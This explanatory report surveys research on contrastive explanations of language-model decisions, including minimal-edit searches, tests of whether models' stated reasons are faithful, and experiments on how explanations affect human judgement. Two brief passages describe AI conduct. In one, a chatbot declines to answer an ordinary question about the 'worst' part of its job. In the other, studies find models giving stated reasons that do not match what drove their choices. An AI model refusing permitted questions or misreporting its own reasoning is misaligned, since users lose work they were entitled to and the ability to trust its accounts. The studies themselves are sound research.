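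The director might not need that access for erasure. The difference between the two words' log-probabilities equals the difference between their scores, so it is enough for the provider to report log-probabilities for both words. The director could delete "design staff", submit the prompt again and see how far the gap shrinks. The result may depend on whether the director deletes the phrase or replaces it, as Basu and Chakraborty found for other attributions.

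### How well score comparisons work

Yin and Neubig tested their method on pairs of sentences in which one word determines the grammatical form of another. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Across 12 kinds of sentence and two models, contrastive attributions generally gave more weight to the determining word than ordinary attributions did, and the ordinary ones did not always do better than random numbers. The test assumes that the model also relies on that word, which is likely but not certain for simple agreement.

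They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to predict which of two words GPT-2 would favour. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with an ordinary gradient attribution and 65.6% with the contrastive version. The gains are small, and GPT-2 is far simpler than a current chatbot.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to mistakes that newer open models make on standard tests. They used a form of layer-wise relevance propagation to trace the difference between the scores back to the prompt. When asked for a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare without commas, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote a comma where "and" would have been acceptable. The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against the comma, though it clearly did in a version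 with 4 billion parameters.

In most of the analysed mistakes outside mathematics, the highlighted words suggested what had gone wrong. Hiding about two of the highest-scoring tokens was typically enough to make the model stop choosing the wrong word, so the scores identified words that affected the choice. Many errors in mathematics remained unexplained, such as a model's preference for the digit 0 over 1 partway through a calculation.

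The method worked only on mistakes for which Tan and colleagues could find the first wrong token and a replacement that would correct the rest of the answer. They found a suitable pair for 41% of the mistakes in mathematics, about 20% of those in coding and in following instructions, and 17% of those in long tasks for AI agents.

Strategic advice may offer even fewer suitable pairs. If a reply opens with a paragraph praising the designers, that paragraph has probably already steered the advice towards distinctive products, long before the word "distinctive" appears. Comparing "distinctive" with "price" would then mostly show that the word is consistent with the first paragraph. Tan and colleagues suggest comparing whole phrases or steps of reasoning instead, but leave this to future work.

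### Searching for the smallest edit

Another way to explain a choice is to find the smallest change to the prompt that would produce the foil. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, built a program that does this for models that choose from a fixed list of answers. It uses the model's second choice as the foil and proceeds as follows:

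1. Use gradients to find the words that most affect the answer, and hide some of them.
2. Have a second language model, trained for the purpose, fill the gaps with text that suits the foil.
3. Run the original model on the edited text, keeping the versions that make the foil most probable.
4. Repeat with more or fewer hidden words, and stop when the model chooses the foil.

The program succeeded for every film review in the test and for at least 91% of the multiple-choice reading questions. The edits changed an average of 17% of the words in the reviews and 33% in the reading passages, and one edit to a review took about 15 seconds. Hiding random words instead of those with large gradients led to larger edits.

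In one passage, a couple writes that they will meet Ann and her children at the train station, and the model answered that the visitors were travelling by train. When the program changed "the train station" to "your home on foot", the model answered "on foot". The edit shows that the model relied on the mention of the station. But it also added the foil, "on foot", to the passage, and the model might have chosen that answer simply because the words appeared there.

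Because it uses gradients, this program needs the model's internals. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, developed a search that only sends prompts and reads replies, and that works on free text. They state the problem as:

$$\text{minimise } f(x_0, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g\big(x_0, \text{LLM}(x_0), \text{LLM}(x)\big) \ge \delta$$

The original prompt is $x_0$, the edited one is $x$, and $f$ is the number of edits between them. $g$ scores how much the new reply differs from the old one in some way the user cares about, and $\delta$ is the smallest difference that counts. One of the paper's scores is another model's estimate of how likely the new reply is to contradict the old one. For the manufacturer, $g$ could be 1 if the reply recommends low prices and 0 if it doesn't.

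Their simpler program replaces one piece of the prompt at a time. If no replacement changes the reply enough, the program keeps the best one and tries the remaining pieces. Editing a 100-word prompt word by word takes 100 queries in the first round, 99 in the second, and up to 5,050 in total. Luss and colleagues therefore added a version with a fixed budget of queries, which it divides between new edits and variations on the most promising earlier ones.

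In one case, a chatbot declined to give an informative answer about the worst part of its job, but gave one when the program changed "worst" to "most important". The edit points to "worst" as the trigger, which would have been hard to find from the refusal alone.

The smallest edit is not always a good explanation. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) warns that searches for the closest edit can find ones that change the model's answer but mean nothing to a person. Language models are especially prone to this because they are sensitive to punctuation. The director would learn more from the smallest edit that makes a real difference to the firm, such as reducing the number of designers from six to one. Each version also needs to be run several times.

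There may also be more than one such edit. The model might recommend low prices if the director removes the designers, and also if the director writes that customers always buy the cheapest scale. Seeing only one of these edits would suggest that one fact decided the recommendation. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse* notes that many methods return only one or a few solutions, although users often benefit from several.

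### Asking the model

The director can also ask, "Why didn't you recommend low prices?" This takes one prompt and works with any chatbot. But as with any rationale, nothing guarantees that the stated reason reflects the scores that determined the recommendation. Winikoff's coffee-fetching agent could give a true answer because its program filtered the conditions and preferences it had used. A language model has no such list to filter, so checking whether its stated reasons for rejecting an option are true requires separate tests.

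The reply may not be contrastive either. Miller complains that AI systems often answer contrastive questions with two complete explanations, one for each option, and leave the user to find the difference. A chatbot does this if it lists the merits of distinctive products and then the drawbacks of low prices. A dual explanation, which gives the arguments for and against the advice, does not necessarily isolate the difference either. The director could ask the model to leave out anything that applies equally to both strategies, which should at least remove the growing market from the list.

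The director can ask the model to edit the prompt instead of giving a reason. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model answers a question, rewrites the text as little as possible so that its own answer would change, and then answers the rewritten version. In one variant, the model identifies the main reason for its first answer before it rewrites the text. The advantage over a written reason is that anyone can check the last answer to see whether the edit produced the foil. The director would do best to paste the edited prompt into a new conversation, where the model can't see which answer the edit was supposed to produce.

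An edit can pass that check and still be larger than it needs to be. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that the edits models propose usually change their answers but go much further than necessary. For example, the model might remove the designers, halve the plant's costs and make every customer care only about price. The new advice would be to compete on price, but the director would have to undo the changes one at a time, asking again each time, to find out which had mattered.

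## Are a model's contrastive explanations true of the model?

The evidence is mixed, and the most direct test used only small models. When a model said it had rejected an option because the option lacked something, adding what was missing made the model choose that option slightly more often. When researchers asked models for the smallest change that would have reversed their answer, the models often proposed a change that did not reverse it.

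Contrastive explanations are unusually easy to test. Suppose the managing director asks why the model didn't recommend low prices, and the answer is that the firm has no large retailer committed to buying its scales. If that is the real reason, adding such a retailer to the prompt should make the model more likely to recommend low prices. The director can check this by adding one and asking again, without having to judge how convincing the explanation is.

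### Supplying what the model said was missing

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran this test on questions about films and people. Each question came with four or six candidate answers and a short profile of each. The model picked a candidate, then named one it had ruled out and stated what that candidate's profile lacked. In a pilot, models gave such a reason for 73% of questions when asked for one, but for only 21% when free to explain their choice in any way. Asking for one did not change how often they picked the right answer.

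One question asked which of two films had the director who died later. Llama 3.1 8B picked *Nootrukku Nooru* and wrote that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then asked the question again in fresh prompts, each with one added sentence:

| Profile that received the sentence | Sentence giving the director's death | Irrelevant sentence |
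|---|---|---|
| *The Hole in the Wall* (rejected) | switched to *The Hole in the Wall* | kept its answer |
| A third film the model had not mentioned | kept its answer | kept its answer |

The software always picked the most probable token, and the unedited question got the same answer every time, so any change in the answer must have come from the edit. The added date came from another film's profile and was false for this one, but that doesn't affect the test, because the only fault given in the model's explanation was that the profile had no date. The irrelevant sentence was about a season of Chilean football.

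In this case the model behaved as its explanation implied, and the explanation gave the new sentence as the reason for switching. The switch was a mistake, because *The Hole in the Wall* was not one of the two films in the question, so a stated reason can affect a model's choice without being a good one.

### A small effect that did not replicate cleanly

The main experiment used six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. To compare the two added sentences, Rastogi counted the cases where only the first made the model switch to the rejected candidate and the cases where only the second did. The odds ratio is the first count divided by the second.

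| Models | Options | Switched only with the missing fact | Switched only with the irrelevant sentence | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Llama 8B, Mistral 7B | 4 | 25 | 7 | 3.57 |
| The same three | 6 | 32 | 15 | 2.13 |
| Three others, all related to Qwen | 4 | 10 | 6 | 1.67 |

Only the result in the top row remained significant after correction for twelve comparisons, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.54 to 8.26. The results in the other two rows are in the same direction, but the last row has too few switches to distinguish a real effect from none.

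The odds ratio of 3.57 also corresponds to a small absolute effect. In the roughly 380 cases in the top row, supplying the missing fact produced a net 18 extra switches, or about 5 in every 100. Among 594 cases where the question depended on the order of two dates and the missing fact was a date, supplying it led to only 59 switches. Models usually kept their answer even after getting the fact they had said was missing.

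If a model really favors candidates with a date of death, adding one to a third candidate should help that candidate too. Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect this effect, but it was significant only with six options, and even that result disappeared when Mistral was excluded.

The strongest result came from the irrelevant sentence rather than the missing fact. With six options, the irrelevant sentence made the model switch to the rejected candidate but not to the third one in 36 cases, and to the third but not to the rejected one in 9. This may be because the rejected candidate is usually the runner-up, so a small change is enough to put it first. Before any edit, it had more than twice the third candidate's probability on average. Rastogi could neither confirm this explanation nor rule it out. Either way, someone who added only the missing fact, with no irrelevant sentence for comparison,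 would attribute some switches to the stated reason when almost any addition would have caused them.

The irrelevant sentences also fitted the profiles less naturally than the missing facts did, much as a line about Chilean football would seem out of place in a film's profile. In the third of cases where the two sentences were closest in fluency, the odds ratio in the four-option run fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer significant. Some of the effect may therefore come from how naturally the sentence reads. Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reason caused the original choice.

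An early version of the program used to read the model's answers mistook a candidate the model had just rejected for its choice in 17% of the replies where this could be checked. This error would have made six of the twelve comparisons appear significant instead of four.

### Complaints that the text refutes

About 32% of the specific complaints in Rastogi's pilot were false, because the supposedly missing fact was in the profile. The rate was almost the same whether or not Rastogi had asked for the complaint. In the manufacturer's case, the equivalent would be a model that rejects low prices on the grounds that the firm has no cost advantage, although the prompt includes its plant's low unit costs.

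Such a complaint is false about the text but could still be true of the model. The model may have rejected low prices because it made no use of the sentence about costs, in which case the explanation faithfully describes a mistake. Or that may have played no part in the advice, and the model produced the complaint only because someone asked for one. The director can't tell which happened, but can find the error by rereading the prompt and has grounds to distrust the advice in either case. Larger commercial models may make this mistake less often than the small ones in the pilot.

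### Edits that overshoot and edits that fall short

When a model rewrites the case to reverse its own answer, the rewrite should be valid and minimal. It is valid if the model gives the other answer when shown the new version in a separate conversation. It is minimal if no smaller edit would also reverse the answer.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* gives the example of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135, whom a model judges to be at high risk of heart disease. Suppose the verdict would change at a pressure of 110 or lower. If a doctor asks what would have changed the verdict and the model answers "80", the answer is valid, but the doctor learns little from it because it would also be valid if the threshold were 130. If the model answers "125", the change in pressure is small, but the verdict would stay the same. The doctor learns where the threshold is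 only if the model answers "110".

To measure both properties, the researchers used three simplified tasks: predicting whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether someone has heart disease. Each task had two to four features and fewer than 2,000 possible cases. They ran every case through each of seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they knew exactly which cases got which answer. For an original case $z$ and the model's rewrite $z'$, they calculated:

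$$\text{excess distance} = d(z, z') - d(z, z^*)$$

Here $z^*$ is the nearest case that gets the other answer, and $d$ is a distance that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between the two extremes of the data. An excess distance of 0.3 means the rewrite went further than necessary by 30% of that range.

The results depended on what the researchers asked for:

| Request | Valid rewrites (income task) | Rewrites that were exactly minimal (all tasks) |
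|---|---|---|
| A change that would reverse the answer | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| The smallest such change | 36.3% | 14.9% |

When o3 wasn't asked for a small change, all its rewrites were valid, but they overshot by an average of 16% of the range for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. In 46% of the cases where it had to make a house expensive enough, it chose the largest house in the data, with the most floors, bedrooms and bathrooms. When it was asked for the smallest change, only about 40% of its rewrites were valid, though these overshot by only 1% or 2%.

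A model would not face this trade-off if it could accurately predict its own thresholds. Without that ability, it can cite a huge change that is almost certain to alter its recommendation, or a small one that may not. For example, the manufacturer's model could generate the explanation that it would recommend low prices if the firm had five designers instead of six, which may be false.

The researchers ruled out unstable answers as the cause of the failed rewrites, because 91% of one Llama model's failed rewrites still failed under all 50 alternative wordings of the task. They also ruled out difficulty with the arithmetic of distances, at least for the reasoning models, which could nearly always pick the closest of four cases. But in 30 reasoning traces that the researchers read, a DeepSeek model never tried to predict its own answer and wrote as if some other model had made the decision.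 Instructing it to predict its own answer raised the share of valid rewrites only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

### Do larger models do better?

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* reports more encouraging results. It tested ten Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and sentence pairs, and every prompt asked for minimal edits. On the reviews, the share of valid edits rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. The larger models' edits also more often changed words that people had marked as evidence.

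The two studies mostly measure different things. In one example from the later study, a model turns a bad review into a good one by replacing three separate criticisms with praise. The edit is valid, but it doesn't show whether replacing one criticism would have been enough. The study scores an edit by how much of the original text it keeps and does not compare it with the smallest edit that would have worked, so an edit can score well even if it changes more than it needed to.

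The tasks also require different knowledge. Almost any reader knows that praise will make a review positive, but finding the income at which a particular model changes its verdict takes knowledge of that model. This probably explains why requests for minimal edits did so much more harm in the earlier study.

The two studies' findings on model size are easier to reconcile. The earlier study found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but its open models all had at least 27 billion parameters. In the later study, most of the improvement with size came below that point, and Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model did no better overall than its 32-billion-parameter model.

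In 15 of 20 combinations of model and task, the edits overlapped most with human evidence when the model first listed the words behind its answer and then changed only those. This method also produced the edits closest to the original text in 15 of the 20 combinations. However, the researchers conclude that it made the edits less faithful, meaning less likely to change the model's answer.

Their figures support this only in part. In 13 of the 20 combinations, listing the words first gave fewer valid edits than keeping the original answer in the conversation, but in 11 it gave more than the plain prompt. The three largest Qwen models did worse on both tasks when they listed the words first than with the plain prompt, so the warning is most relevant to bigger models. Asking a model to name its reasons first can make its edits look more sensible without making them a more accurate account of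 how the model decides.

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found a similar gap when models picked out the important parts of a text. The selections largely matched human judgement but did not fully match what drove the models' answers. Edits written by the models also sometimes failed to change the answer, but a simple remedy is to generate several and test each one.

If 36% of attempts succeed and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of seven works is $1 - 0.64^7$, or about 96%. Real attempts at the same case are not independent, because if one fails, the next is more likely to fail too. Still, the director could collect several edits that work and keep the smallest. The evidence would then come from testing the edits the model suggests.

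### A correct reason with a remedy that fails

A reason can be true and still fail Rastogi's kind of test. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, either of which is enough to exclude it under the rules. Given the rules and the application, Gemma 4 12B gave only the assets as the reason for the refusal. A family that believed this could reduce its assets, reapply and be refused again because of the home.

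Arunkumar tested the explanations that 20 models gave for refusals under seven sets of rules, covering welfare benefits and access to computer systems. Depending on the model, 74% to 97% of the explanations gave a true reason, and 23% to 99% cited enough facts that changing them in some way would reverse the refusal. The leading commercial models scored at least 92% overall, but they averaged 84% when a refusal had four or more independent reasons.

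Advice on what to do was worse. Arunkumar asked three small open models what the applicant should change. More than 80% of their explanations proposed a usable change, but making exactly that change reversed the refusal only 17% to 21% of the time.

The models only explained decisions made by a fixed set of rules, so the study doesn't show whether models describe their own choices correctly. It does show why a failed repair is ambiguous. The manufacturer's model might have rejected low prices both because the firm has no large retailer and because its rivals have just cut their prices. If either reason alone is enough, adding a large retailer won't change the advice, even though the stated reason was true.

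Asking for all the reasons helps. When Arunkumar told the models to name every rule behind a refusal, the share of explanations that cited enough facts rose by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had started below 90%. The director should therefore ask for everything that counted against low prices, not just the main reason.

### A check the director can run

The director can adapt Rastogi's test to the firm's own question:

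1. Ask why the model didn't recommend low prices, and ask for every reason.
2. Check whether the prompt already contains anything the model says is missing.
3. Add one missing strength to the original prompt, and ask the original question about 20 times, each time in a new conversation.
4. Do the same with the unedited prompt, and with an irrelevant sentence of similar length and style in the same place.
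5. Do the same with a strength that also favours low prices but that the model didn't mention.

The added sentences don't have to be true, as long as nobody acts on the advice that follows. These invented results show how to read the test:

| Sentence added to the prompt | Low prices recommended, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| A supermarket chain has agreed to buy 100,000 scales a year for five years. | 13 |
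| A local contractor has agreed to repaint the offices every year for five years. | 3 |
| A steel supplier has agreed to cut its prices by a tenth for five years. | 12 |

The supermarket contract clearly affects the advice. If it had no more effect than the repainting, a gap as large as 13 to 3 would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000. But the cheaper steel, which the model never mentioned, had almost the same effect. The model seems to respond to anything that makes low prices more attractive, so there is no good reason to single out the missing retailer as the explanation for the original recommendation. If the cheaper steel had led to only 4 recommendations of low prices, the evidence for the stated reason would be much stronger.

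A rise from 2 to 5 out of 20 could easily be chance. Reliably detecting an effect of five percentage points, like the one in Rastogi's best run, would take more than 400 repetitions of each version. In their own experiments with edited prompts, Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective only if it changed the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective only if it changed the rate by 15 or less. They also filtered out edits that changed several things at once. By that standard, the sentence about the supermarket should not also mention that the chain admires the firm's designs.

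The director should count changes in the recommendation, not mentions of the new fact. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), researchers raised a probability stated in decision problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in 92% to 97% of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. A reply that discusses the supermarket at length but still recommends distinctive products counts as no change.

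A clear result shows the director how the advice depends on having a large retailer, which is useful if the firm could find one. It doesn't establish what produced the first recommendation. A guaranteed buyer is a good reason to compete on price, so a sensible adviser might change its recommendation after learning of one, even if the lack of a buyer played no part in the first recommendation. The result also doesn't show that either strategy is right for the firm.

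If the advice doesn't change, the director can supply all the missing strengths at once, in case one remaining obstacle was enough to rule out low prices. If the model still recommends distinctive products 18 times out of 20, the obstacles in its explanation were not what kept it from recommending low prices. The general leaning towards differentiation that Romasanta and colleagues found would be a more likely reason, even though the model's explanation didn't include it.

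## Do contrastive explanations help people decide?

In one large experiment, contrastive explanations helped people learn a task but did not improve the decisions they made while an AI was advising them. Dual explanations, which give arguments for and against the AI's answer, seem to help people reject wrong answers but may also lead them to reject some right ones. Showing evidence about every option without recommending any worked well in one experiment and made no difference to accuracy in another. None of these experiments tested managers choosing a strategy.

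The experiments measured how people decided, not whether the explanations were faithful. Some of the explanations did not come from the model that gave the answer.

### Explaining the difference from a likely human choice

People who rely on AI advice often don't get better at the task themselves. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to one-sided explanations, which list everything in favour of the AI's choice and may never address the person's mistake. They built a system that predicts what a person would probably choose and explains only why the AI's choice is better than that choice.

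In their test, participants picked the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. One of these people, Natalie, is 62, retired and fairly inactive. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. The system has four modules:

1. The task model chooses the AI's recommendation (the fact). For Natalie, it chooses Pilates.
2. The human model predicts what most people would choose (the foil), which is resistance training.
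3. The contrast module works out how the two differ. Pilates is better for flexibility.
4. The presentation module, which uses GPT-4, puts the difference into words and adds everyday knowledge, such as that Pilates lengthens the muscles.

The participant reads that many people would choose resistance training, that the AI suggests Pilates, and that resistance training may build more muscle but Pilates does more for flexibility.

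The task model and the human model score exercises with the same formula but different weights:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = w \cdot g(x,y)$$

Here $g(x,y)$ is a list of numbers that describes how well exercise $y$ fits the fitness, goals and preferences of person $x$, and $w$ sets how much each number counts. The researchers estimated one set of weights, $w_e$, from an exercise scientist's rankings and another from crowd workers' choices. The contrast module compares the two exercises entry by entry, using the expert's weights:

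$$\Delta = w_e \circ g(x, y_{\text{fact}}) - w_e \circ g(x, y_{\text{foil}})$$

The symbol $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. Positive entries in $\Delta$ are advantages of the AI's choice, and negative entries are advantages of the foil. The explanation omits entries of zero, just as the comparison between the manufacturer's two strategies omitted the growing market.

### Better learning, but no better decisions

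Buçinca and colleagues randomly assigned 628 crowd workers to five groups. Each worker chose exercises for five people without help, then for 14 people with their group's form of help, and then for five more without help. The researchers set the AI to be right in 10 of the 14 cases. They measured learning by how well each worker did on the last five choices, adjusted for how well that worker had done on the first five.

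| Help in the middle stage | Wrong advice followed | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice, shown after they had chosen | 59% | 43% |

People who had seen contrasts with the predicted choice learned significantly more than those who had seen one-sided explanations. The gain was modest, at 0.4 correct answers on a five-question test. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation) was 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.60.

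Compared with no help, the effect size was 0.65 for these contrasts and a non-significant 0.30 for one-sided explanations. These comparisons are less reliable because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% from the groups with AI help but not from the group without it, which probably made the AI groups look slightly better.

It is less clear why the contrasts helped. If they work by correcting readers' mistakes, readers should learn more from a well-predicted foil than from a random one. They did, but the effect size was only 0.26 and the result was marginal (p = 0.09 after correction for multiple comparisons). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a randomly chosen exercise was usually a reasonable option.

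Explanations that used the participant's own choice as the foil did not produce significantly more learning than one-sided explanations, even though that choice should be the best foil. When participants had already agreed with the AI, they got a one-sided explanation, which may have weakened the effect. Some of the benefit of contrastive explanations may come from comparing two options, whether or not the reader would have chosen the foil.

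While the AI was helping, participants chose correctly 56% of the time with the predicted contrast and 58% with a one-sided explanation. The difference was not significant, and Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the extra learning did not reduce accuracy. But the confidence interval for the effect size runs from −0.39 to 0.10, so a moderate loss is possible. Both groups did much better than people without help, who were right 31% of the time, but worse than the 71% they would have scored by always following the AI.

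The contrastive explanations also didn't reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people with any form of AI help chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who answered the same questions alone. The study's design may partly explain this, because whenever the AI's recommendation was wrong, the predicted foil was wrong too, so the explanation compared two bad options. The managing director, however, is choosing between only two strategies, so if the recommended one is wrong, the foil is right.

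The study took a typical participant about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether the learning lasts. The benefit also varied between people. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about willingness to consider opposing views got 52% right after seeing the predicted contrasts, compared with 42% for those who scored low.

### Arguments on both sides

A contrastive explanation still supports the AI's choice. The MIT Solve researchers suggested showing reasons on both sides instead. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had already tested such dual explanations in fact-checking, though it calls them contrastive.

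Eighty crowd workers, 16 in each of five groups, judged whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. The claims came from a game in which players try to fool one another. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly. The one-sided explanation gave ChatGPT's verdict and the reasons for it. The dual explanation showed two texts that ChatGPT generated separately, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, without a verdict.

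| What people saw with the claim | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Dual explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Compared with the one-sided explanation, the dual explanation raised accuracy by 21 percentage points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 when ChatGPT was right. Both differences were significant. At these rates, the gains and losses would cancel out if ChatGPT were right 60% of the time. It was right more often than that, so the dual explanation would have led to about six fewer correct judgements in every 100.

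The dual explanation worked best when the weaker argument had obvious flaws. One true claim stated that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. ChatGPT's argument against it cited proposed future missions as proof of other visits, and said that having 14 moons contradicted having "more than 13". In other cases, ChatGPT failed to argue its assigned side, so both explanations gave the same verdict.

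Contrastive explanations worked less well when ChatGPT invented facts. One example was the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The argument for this claim presented it as a fact from Wikipedia, while the argument against it gave his correct rank, fifth. Some readers believed the wrong argument. Newer models may be better at making a weak argument look strong, which would make such errors harder to spot.

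### Do dual explanations alone improve judgement?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) claim that contrastive explanations help people decide. They gave five groups of 25 people mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems themselves.

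Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that shows its full reasoning trace, and judged whether each was correct. The researchers selected the problems so that four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgement on top of their basic pay.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
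|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| One-sided post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, and reasoning traces widened it most. People with traces and people with dual explanations both judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the dual explanation made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

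Dual explanations and summaries of the trace both led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, though the summaries had a smaller effect. The paper nevertheless describes the dual explanation as the only one that did both.

The fall in the share of wrong answers that people accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, is also uncertain. Each figure comes from about 100 judgements, so the gap of 7.3 points is about one standard error. If dual explanations had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about three times in ten. The result is probably less certain still, because each person made several of the judgements.

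The evidence that the other formats do harm is also weak. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Every kind of explanation reduced this share, from 47.3% with the answer alone to between 40.9% and 43.9%, although they write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increased it. A different measure, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, rose only with the one-sided explanation, by less than four percentage points.

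The figures do fit the narrower claim that dual explanations help people choose which answers to accept without raising how many they accept. People accepted 57.3% of all answers both with a dual explanation and with no explanation, but chose better with the dual explanation. Traces and one-sided explanations raised overall acceptance to about 65%. If accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice, the dual explanation is more attractive than the reasoning trace, even though the two tied.

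Palod and colleagues' result also agrees better with Si and colleagues' than it first appears. In both experiments, people accepted fewer right answers and rejected more wrong ones with dual explanations than with one-sided ones. Palod and colleagues' rates imply that the two formats are equally good when the AI is right about 64% of the time, close to the 60% threshold in fact-checking. Dual explanations did better in Palod and colleagues' experiment because the AI was right only half the time. Both experiments were small, so these thresholds are rough.

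Dual explanations may also make people doubt an answer they already know. Among participants who said they knew the solution immediately, 80.0% of judgements were correct when they saw only the AI's answer, compared with 61.5% when they saw a dual explanation. This group probably includes few judgements, because the researchers chose problems that participants would find too hard. Among people who thought they could solve the problem with more time, accuracy was higher with the dual explanation (64.0%) than with no explanation (47.4%).

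One-sided explanations can also help people both accept an AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports this for questions from the LSAT, the reasoning test for American law schools. With an explanation written by a language model, people agreed with 89.2% of right predictions and corrected 47.5% of wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% when they saw the prediction alone. The explanations may have helped because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it.

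### Is evidence better than argument?

In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who read the Wikipedia passages were correct 73% of the time overall, compared with 74% for people who read the one-sided explanation. When ChatGPT was wrong, accuracy fell much less with the passages. The dual explanation was not significantly better than the passages in either case. Reading the passages took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the one-sided explanation. Showing people both the passages and the one-sided explanation took as long as showing the passages alone and did not make them significantly more accurate.

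*Show me the evidence* (2026), a later fact-checking study, gives more support for combining explanations with source documents. People who could open the documents judged the AI's verdicts well whichever type of explanation they saw. About two thirds of them opened every document, probably because the documents were in the same window as the claim.

The director can use this approach for some parts of the manufacturer's advice, such as the plant's unit costs. But no set of passages states whether the firm should compete on price.

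### What people like and what helps them

People's opinions of explanations do not reliably show what effects the explanations have. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, although a different model had written these after the answer was given. They said yes for only 56.5% of the reasoning traces, which came from the model that gave the answer. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned.

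Winikoff compared people's opinions of full and contrastive explanations more directly, using the kind of software agent that fetched its own staff card to get coffee. The analysis covered 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. They saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, and at the end everyone compared the two kinds of explanation.

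Contrastive explanations raised trust in both machines by about half a point on a five-point scale. However, people preferred them in only two of the six scenarios, preferred the full explanation in two others, and had no clear preference in the rest. People who read contrastive explanations felt they understood the system better in just one scenario, and they did not rate the explanations higher in quality.

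In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who read none. The machines behaved sensibly throughout, so more trust was appropriate, but this also means the study can't show whether contrastive explanations would help people notice a bad choice.

Winikoff suggests that people preferred the full explanation in one scenario because the contrastive explanation used a poorly chosen foil. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing it in the air. A reader who wondered why the robot was flipping the pancake at all would have wanted to know that it was ready, which the explanation left out. This account is plausible, but Winikoff did not test it by varying the foil.

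Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, found stronger support for contrastive explanations. One of their programs decided on nursery places. A reader might expect a child who already has good childcare to go on the waiting list, but the program gave one such child priority because the parents' jobs were demanding. Users generally preferred explanations that addressed the expected outcome, and found them most valuable when they had expected a different prediction.

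In a second study, on heart disease, users most often chose to follow up by asking what would have to change for them to get a different prediction. They chose this question whether their goal was to change the prediction, keep it or just understand it.

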